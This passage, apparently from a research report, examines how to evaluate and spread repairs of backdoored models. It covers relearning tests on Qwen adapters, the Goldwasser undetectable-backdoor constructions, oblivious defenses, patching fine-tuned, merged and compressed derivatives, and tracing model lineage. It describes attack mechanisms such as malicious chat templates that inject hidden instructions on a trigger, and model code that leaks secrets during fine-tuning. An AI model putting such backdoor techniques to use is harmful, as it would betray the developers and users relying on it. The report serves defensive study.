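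A second 2024 paper on image classifiers, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found similar remnants of backdoors without retraining. It compared the behaviour of the neurons most involved in a backdoor before and after repair. By this measure, much of the backdoor remained after various defences, although ASR was low. The same may be true of Huang and colleagues' agent, which behaved normally but still showed internal traces of an old trigger.

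### Relearning in language models

Fu and Gao ran the same kind of test on language models whose backdoors were in low-rank adapters. In their main example, an adapter made a small Qwen model output a harmful command. The table shows the attack success rate on 12 prompts after one and two passes over a few poisoned examples.

| Starting point | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes |
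|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter with six of its eight directions removed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with directions from a clean adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Base model that never had a backdoor | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The row for the clean base model is the most important. That model learned the backdoor completely in two passes, so a tester who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that it had contained one. A useful test checks whether a repaired model relearns the backdoor faster than a comparable clean model learns it. The difference is obvious after one pass, and it also showed in the training loss, which was 0.40 for the adapter with one direction removed and 2.27 for the clean base. Models given most of the other weight-editing repairs in the study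 also returned to between 92% and 100% after one pass.

After six directions were removed from the adapter, the model relearned the backdoor no faster than a clean model learned it, but the removal also took out about two-thirds of the adapter's main matrix, measured by size. Deleting the whole adapter gave the same protection. A developer can always delete a suspect adapter and start again, but has no equivalent option when the backdoor is in the base model.

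These experiments also clarify what "distance" means in Min and colleagues' explanation. When Fu and Gao more than doubled the size of a poisoned adapter by adding random noise, it still relearned the backdoor in one pass. When they scrambled it without changing its size, it behaved like the clean base. They also removed directions one at a time, and as the adapter's response to the trigger fell from 58% to 12% of its original size, ASR after one pass fell from 100% to zero. A repair therefore has to remove the response to the trigger, and a large change to the weights is not enough by itself.

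Fu and Gao report that NEEDLE did badly even before retraining, with an attack success rate of 33.5% on the 1,000 prompts. This is probably weak evidence about NEEDLE itself, because Fu and Gao's version removes only the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the protected direction, while Kim and colleagues' original formula removes the backdoor component completely. Nobody seems to have run a relearning test on the original method.

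*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired copies of the picture-and-text model LLaVA. Copies repaired by earlier methods regained a high attack success rate from as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the backdoor took longer to return in copies repaired by the paper's own method. The comparison didn't include a never-backdoored model as a control, so we can't tell how closely the copies repaired by this method match one.

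A model can also resist relearning because the repair has badly damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of a Llama model after attempts to remove dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking. Two versions that otherwise worked normally regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on that knowledge. Some others regained little only because their general behaviour had collapsed.

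A relearning test needs the real trigger or a good reconstruction of it, so it can't rule out an unknown backdoor. It also needs a similar clean model, which the owner of a suspect base model may not have. The test is most clearly useful to developers who will fine-tune a repaired model on data they can't fully check, because a few poisoned examples might restore the old behaviour.

### A fuller set of measures

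A better evaluation would report several results side by side, each with its own comparison.

| What to measure | What to compare it with | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, judged by meaning, with the number of independent prompts | The same prompts without the trigger | Attacks in new words |
| Quality of answers to triggered prompts | Quality without the trigger | A model that refuses or talks nonsense instead |
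| Response to variants of the trigger and to unrelated odd strings | A clean model with similar fine-tuning | Triggers nobody planted deliberately |
| Individual test scores, refusals and KL divergence on clean prompts | The backdoored model and a clean one | Damage that an average hides |
| Speed of relearning | A clean model given the same retraining | A backdoor that is only suppressed |

Most published repairs have been checked with at most two or three of these tests. A company repairing a downloaded model usually has no clean version to compare it with. If it also doesn't know the trigger, it can do little more than check that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and try unusual strings in case one sets off the backdoor.

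### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Better tests can't catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are backdoored models that no efficient method can distinguish from clean ones.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers a client, such as a bank, that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can deliver a classifier with a backdoor and keep the secret key to it. With the key, the company can flip the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The bank can run any test on the classifier that takes a realistic amount of computing.

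The first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the decision. Someone without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. Someone who reads the code might still notice the checker.

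Their second construction hides the backdoor even from a client who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest company draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company does the same but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. Finding the pattern would mean solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

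Suppose someone offers an inspection D that accepts or rejects a network after reading its weights. If D runs in a feasible amount of time, the proof implies that

|P(D accepts a clean network) − P(D accepts a backdoored network)| ≈ 0

where the difference is too small to be of any use. An inspection that passes 99% of clean networks must therefore also pass about 99% of these backdoored ones. This rules out a general certificate, meaning an efficient check that would work on every model and reliably reject the backdoored ones.

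Despite the proof, some backdoors can be detected, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found most of the simple ones it was tested on. In the second construction, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. It is also unknown whether that backdoor would survive further training, and large language models are very different from the network with one hidden layer that the construction uses.

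*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker would be unable to plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

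Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule was that the number in one position had to be at least 512, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using a secret key, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

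This is reassuring about poisoned web text, but the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger lacks them. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

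A client could instead ask for proof that the company trained the model honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the code. Producing it would also take much more work than the training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. The method requires the correct answers to have some known structure, but assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model.

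The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose the model is right on most inputs but may be wrong on x, because x contains a trigger. The defender picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

In an invented example, the correct function is f(x) = 3x, with numbers that wrap round to 0 after 100. The attacker has made the model answer 0 when x = 20, although the right answer is 60. The defender picks r = 47 and asks the model for f(20 + 47) and f(47). The model gives f(67) = 201 − 101 = 100 and f(47) = 141 − 101 = 40, and the difference is 60. The defender gets the right answer without asking the model about x = 20 or knowing that its answer there was wrong.

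This works because x + r and r are each completely random on their own, so the attacker can't steer either towards a bad input. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Using three different values of r and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of error to about 0.1%. The defender can check the model's overall accuracy beforehand on a random sample.

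With ordinary real numbers that have to stay within a fixed range, x + r may fall outside the range, and it is no longer random in the right way. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line through x, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly random. If the points lie at distances s and s′ from x in the same direction, and the model's answers there are y and y′, then

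f(x) = (s′y − sy′) / (s′ − s)

The method repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples. But small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of about n. Similar methods work for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees.

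The random points have to come from the whole range of inputs. A common defence against adversarial examples runs the model on inputs close to x and combines the outputs, but an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its outputs on all of those nearby inputs.

The main obstacle to using this idea on language models is that no one knows how to turn a prompt into several random prompts whose answers would combine into the answer to the original. For example, you can't add a random question to a request for a cake recipe and then subtract the answer. You can reword the request, but the new versions stay close to the original, so a trigger based on its subject or on a date would probably survive.

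Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether real-world data often has suitable structure. Even if language has that structure, the method for linear functions corrects one answer at a time and doesn't change the weights. A company could use something like it to protect its own service, but anyone who downloaded the model would still get the backdoor.

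## Getting a repair to models already built on the base

Patching a base model fixes only one set of weights. A provider that runs the model as a cloud service can replace it for every client at once, but each downloaded copy keeps the backdoor until its owner patches or replaces it.

### When the provider runs the model

After a repair with Mudjacking, the provider replaces the old feature extractor with the repaired one, and clients get the new version with their next request. Liu and colleagues note that clients may then have to retrain their classifiers on the new vectors. Training one or two layers is quick, but the client needs its labelled data again. A client that has stored old vectors, for instance in a photo search index, may have to recompute those too. The provider could run both versions for a few weeks to ease the change, but the backdoored version would stay in use during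 that time.

The provider may be hosting a public model that someone else released. In that case, its repair protects its own clients but not anyone who runs the same model elsewhere.

### When people have downloaded the weights

Suppose a laboratory releases a language model called Alder, which has a backdoor. A software company fine-tunes Alder on customer-service conversations and publishes the result as Birch. A hobbyist averages the weights of Birch and another fine-tune of Alder to make Cedar. Someone else compresses Cedar to run on a laptop and calls the result Dogwood. The laboratory then learns of the backdoor and publishes a repaired Alder.

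| Model | What its owner has to know | What its owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | That Alder has a fault | Fine-tune the repaired Alder, or carry the repair over to Birch |
| Cedar | That both of its parents came from Alder | Merge repaired versions of both parents, or repair Cedar directly |
| Dogwood | That Cedar descends from Alder | Compress a repaired Cedar |

The laboratory can put a notice on Alder's page, but it can't change other people's copies and probably has no list of who made them. Reports of failures don't easily reach the laboratory either. A Dogwood user who sees a failure will probably complain to the repackager, who can't easily tell whether the fault began in Dogwood, Cedar, Birch or Alder.

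The repair can be downloaded as a file much smaller than the full model. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) stored the difference between two versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about 3 GB, roughly a fifth of the full model's size. Average test scores hardly changed when the method was used on a Qwen model, but the stored difference is approximate, so a developer would still have to check that it hadn't lost part of a backdoor repair.

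*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes an even lighter update, in which a vendor sends customers a small learned prefix to put before every prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so a backdoor would remain for anyone who ran the model without the prefix.

### Adding the repair to a derivative

Birch's makers may not want to repeat their fine-tuning, or may no longer have the data. They could instead add the laboratory's change to their own model. Let W₀ be Alder's original weights, R the change made by the repair, and T the change made by the company's fine-tuning:

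repaired Alder = W₀ + R

Birch = W₀ + T

repaired Birch = W₀ + T + R

Adding T to the repaired Alder gives the same sum. If Birch is a low-rank adapter in a separate file, its owner can get this result just by loading the adapter onto the repaired base.

Cedar is the average of Birch and a second fine-tune, whose change is U, so its weights are W₀ + ½T + ½U. Because both parents contain all of W₀, Cedar does too, and it needs all of R. If the second parent had come from a different, clean base, the merge would contain Alder's weights scaled by ½, and ½R would be the natural amount to try.

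Dogwood is harder to repair because compression rounds the weights. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 0.1, and the repair raises a weight in Cedar from 0.234 to 0.254. Compressing the repaired Cedar stores that weight as 0.3. But Dogwood already stores the old weight as 0.2, and adding 0.02 gives 0.22, which rounds back to 0.2, so the repair is lost. The repackager should therefore compress Cedar's repaired full-precision weights again.

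There is some evidence that this kind of addition keeps a model useful. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the change made by fine-tuning one version of a model and added it to another version, for example between Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The resulting model was often about as good as one fine-tuned directly. A patched base should differ less from the original than two releases differ from each other, so Birch would probably keep its skills. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) warns that plain addition may fail when two bases differ a lot, for instance because they were trained from different random weights.

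No one seems to have published a test of whether this removes the backdoor, which would mean repairing a backdoored base language model, adding R to its fine-tuned descendants and measuring the attack success rate (ASR).

The closest result is the CLIP test described earlier, in which Abdelraheem and colleagues used a removal vector from one classifier to repair others. But the attacker had put the same kind of backdoor into each classifier separately, so none had inherited it from the base.

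*Plato's Form* is also somewhat encouraging. Its method is meant for a service to which owners submit suspect models, and it reuses one collection of backdoor vectors across many of them. The paper reports an ASR below 10% after repair, with less than a 3% drop in ordinary performance. But for each model, the method has to choose the best-matching vector and the layers to edit, which is more work than sending everyone the same file.

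### What safety patches show about portability

Researchers have done more work on the related problem of restoring a model's refusals, which fine-tuning often weakens. Several teams have tried to do this with one patch for all the models built on a base.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, considered a provider that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the weights, so it can patch every customer's model itself. An existing method, RESTA, makes a patch by training a deliberately unsafe copy of the base and subtracting:

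patch = W_base − W_unsafe

It then adds a scaled version of this patch to each fine-tuned model. TRACE trains the patch instead. It fine-tunes the base on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data. After each step it adjusts the patch to restore refusals without making ordinary answers worse, so the patch has to work on models with different amounts of damage.

The table gives the share of safe answers from a Llama model with 8 billion weights after fine-tuning on three different sets of harmful data.

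| Harmful examples | No patch | RESTA | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 99% | 100% |
| 500 | 10% | 15% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 8% | 100% |

RESTA's patch repaired one model almost completely and did little or nothing for two others with the same base. TRACE worked on all three, and its patch changed accuracy on customers' ordinary tasks by at most 1.7 points. Li and colleagues tested only refusals, but a laboratory could try the same approach with a backdoor by simulating ordinary fine-tuning and training the repair to work at every stage.

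Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch on public models made by other people. They found a direction linked to safe behaviour in the base model's activations and strengthened it in each derivative's weights. Across eight derivatives of a small Llama model, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the original model's 55.8. With RESTA instead, the average rose to 56.7.

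Three of the eight got slightly worse overall with the new patch when the researchers also counted help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. On four relatives of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, the safety score rose by 5.6 points, but the score for accepting harmless requests fell by 7.6. The three AI judges all agreed on only 22.4% of answers, so small differences don't mean much. Still, it would be unwise to send out one patch and assume it worked everywhere.

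### When the repair depends on a direction

Some repairs, such as NEEDLE, stop a model's layers from adding anything along a direction b to its activations. The direction that works for the base may not work for a derivative. Han and Takahashi compared each derivative's refusal direction with its base's and found cosine similarities from 0.18 to 1.00 among the small Llama models. A backdoor's direction could also differ between a base and its derivatives.

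Even if it stays put, adding R to a derivative isn't the same as repeating the edit. NEEDLE's formula makes bᵀ(W₀ + R) = 0 for the base. For Birch, the result would be

bᵀ(W₀ + T + R) = bᵀT

so anything that fine-tuning had added along b would remain. Applying the formula to Birch's own weights would remove that part too. A laboratory could therefore publish the directions as well as the repaired weights and let each owner redo the edit.

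Directions are harder to move between separately trained models, because each model arranges its activations differently. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a direction copied unchanged from one small Pythia model to another tended to have the opposite of its intended effect. The paper proposes estimating the rotation between the two models from a batch of activations and applying it to the direction before transferring it. Han and Takahashi cite other work that used a mapping between activations to transfer this kind of edit across model families. Derivatives start from the same weights, so the problem should usually be milder for them.

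### Why each derivative needs its own test

Birch's makers might fine-tune the repaired Alder from scratch, but this could weaken the repair. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits to a model's knowledge cause small, local changes in its activations, which later fine-tuning can overwrite.

Finding the repair still in the weights after fine-tuning doesn't prove that it still works. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined 20 fine-tuning runs on models with a behavioural edit built into their weights. Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, yet the behaviour it was meant to change could still return by other routes. Neither study tested backdoor repairs, but both give good reason to rerun the triggered prompts after fine-tuning.

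A compressed model needs its own test, because an attacker can design a backdoor that appears only after compression. The original model could pass every test and the compressed version could still misbehave. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) tries to remove this kind of backdoor.

### Finding the descendants

Before a laboratory can warn people, it has to find the models built on its base. On Hugging Face, developers can name a model's parent in a tag, but the tag is optional and the site doesn't verify it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models list no parent. According to Laufer and colleagues, about a third don't have a model card, the page that describes a model. Records can also be false. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model.

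Their tool infers a model's origin by comparing a 100 to 300 MB sample of its weights, always taken from the same positions, with samples from 37 known base models. In a test on 13 models with well-documented origins, it picked the right parent every time and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings. The test was small and left out two models. The tool found no match for one, whose makers had added layers. The other was a compressed copy in a format the tool couldn't fully read.

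The tool can also estimate what went into a merge. A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, so the samples obey

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

where y is the sample from the merge, xᵢ is the sample from candidate parent i, and αᵢ is that parent's share. For one model with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Someone still has to supply the list of candidates. If the true parent isn't on it, the shares can be misleading.

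Knowing that two models are related doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) determines the order using other models, called witnesses. For merges of two models from the same family, it correctly identified the merge as a descendant of the family's original model about 96% to 97% of the time with one witness, and at least 97.5% of the time with all of them. It also identified the original model, and which model was the parent in every parent-child pair, in three families after 8-bit compression. But it can't identify which two models went into a merge.

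These methods need the weights, which a company may keep private while offering the model as a service. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced image generators to their base models using only the pictures they produced. They matched lightly fine-tuned or merged models to the right base for 551 of 576 sets of pictures, but did so for only one of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned for a particular style.

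Such tools cannot detect distillation, which leaves no trace in the weights, and a determined developer can disguise a copied model. A confirmed match shows only that a model descends from the base, so the owner still has to test whether the backdoor survived.

### Signatures and bills of materials

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file. Dogwood's repackager could use one to confirm that a repaired Alder came from the laboratory and that nobody had altered it since. A bill of materials lists what went into a product, such as its base model, datasets and software. If Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each had an accurate one, a search for Alder would find all three.

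Neither a signature nor a bill of materials shows that a model has no backdoor. The laboratory could have signed the original Alder in good faith, and that signature would still be valid after someone found the backdoor. A bill of materials could correctly list a web dataset that nobody knew was poisoned. Users also need some way to learn that the laboratory has withdrawn a version, because the old file will still pass a signature check.

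The laboratory's signature doesn't carry over to derivatives either, since fine-tuning or compression produces a different file. Each owner would have to sign a record of which model they started with and what they did to it. Conventional software has a standard for such records, SLSA, which can document a program's history from build to deployment. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, report that open models have no equivalent guarantee for the chat templates that come with them.

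### What a weight repair can't reach

The chat template that wraps each prompt is a small program. Fogel and colleagues showed that a malicious template can add hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears, without any change to the model's weights. Across 18 models, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, with no measurable loss when the trigger was absent. Hugging Face's automated scans didn't flag the altered files.

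This matters for repairs because volunteers make many of the compressed files that people use. A volunteer could package the laboratory's repaired weights with a bad template. The weights would pass every test in this report, but the product would still have a backdoor. The remedy is to compare the template with the original developer's and replace it if they differ.

Some models also come with code that has to run before anyone can use them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require such code. In their demonstration, malicious code made a model memorise passwords and keys from a company's private data as the company fine-tuned it. The attacker could later extract them by querying the finished product.

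Starting from a repaired base wouldn't prevent this, because the code puts the fault into the weights during the company's own training. The company would have to replace the code, fine-tune again from clean weights and change any passwords or keys that were in the data.
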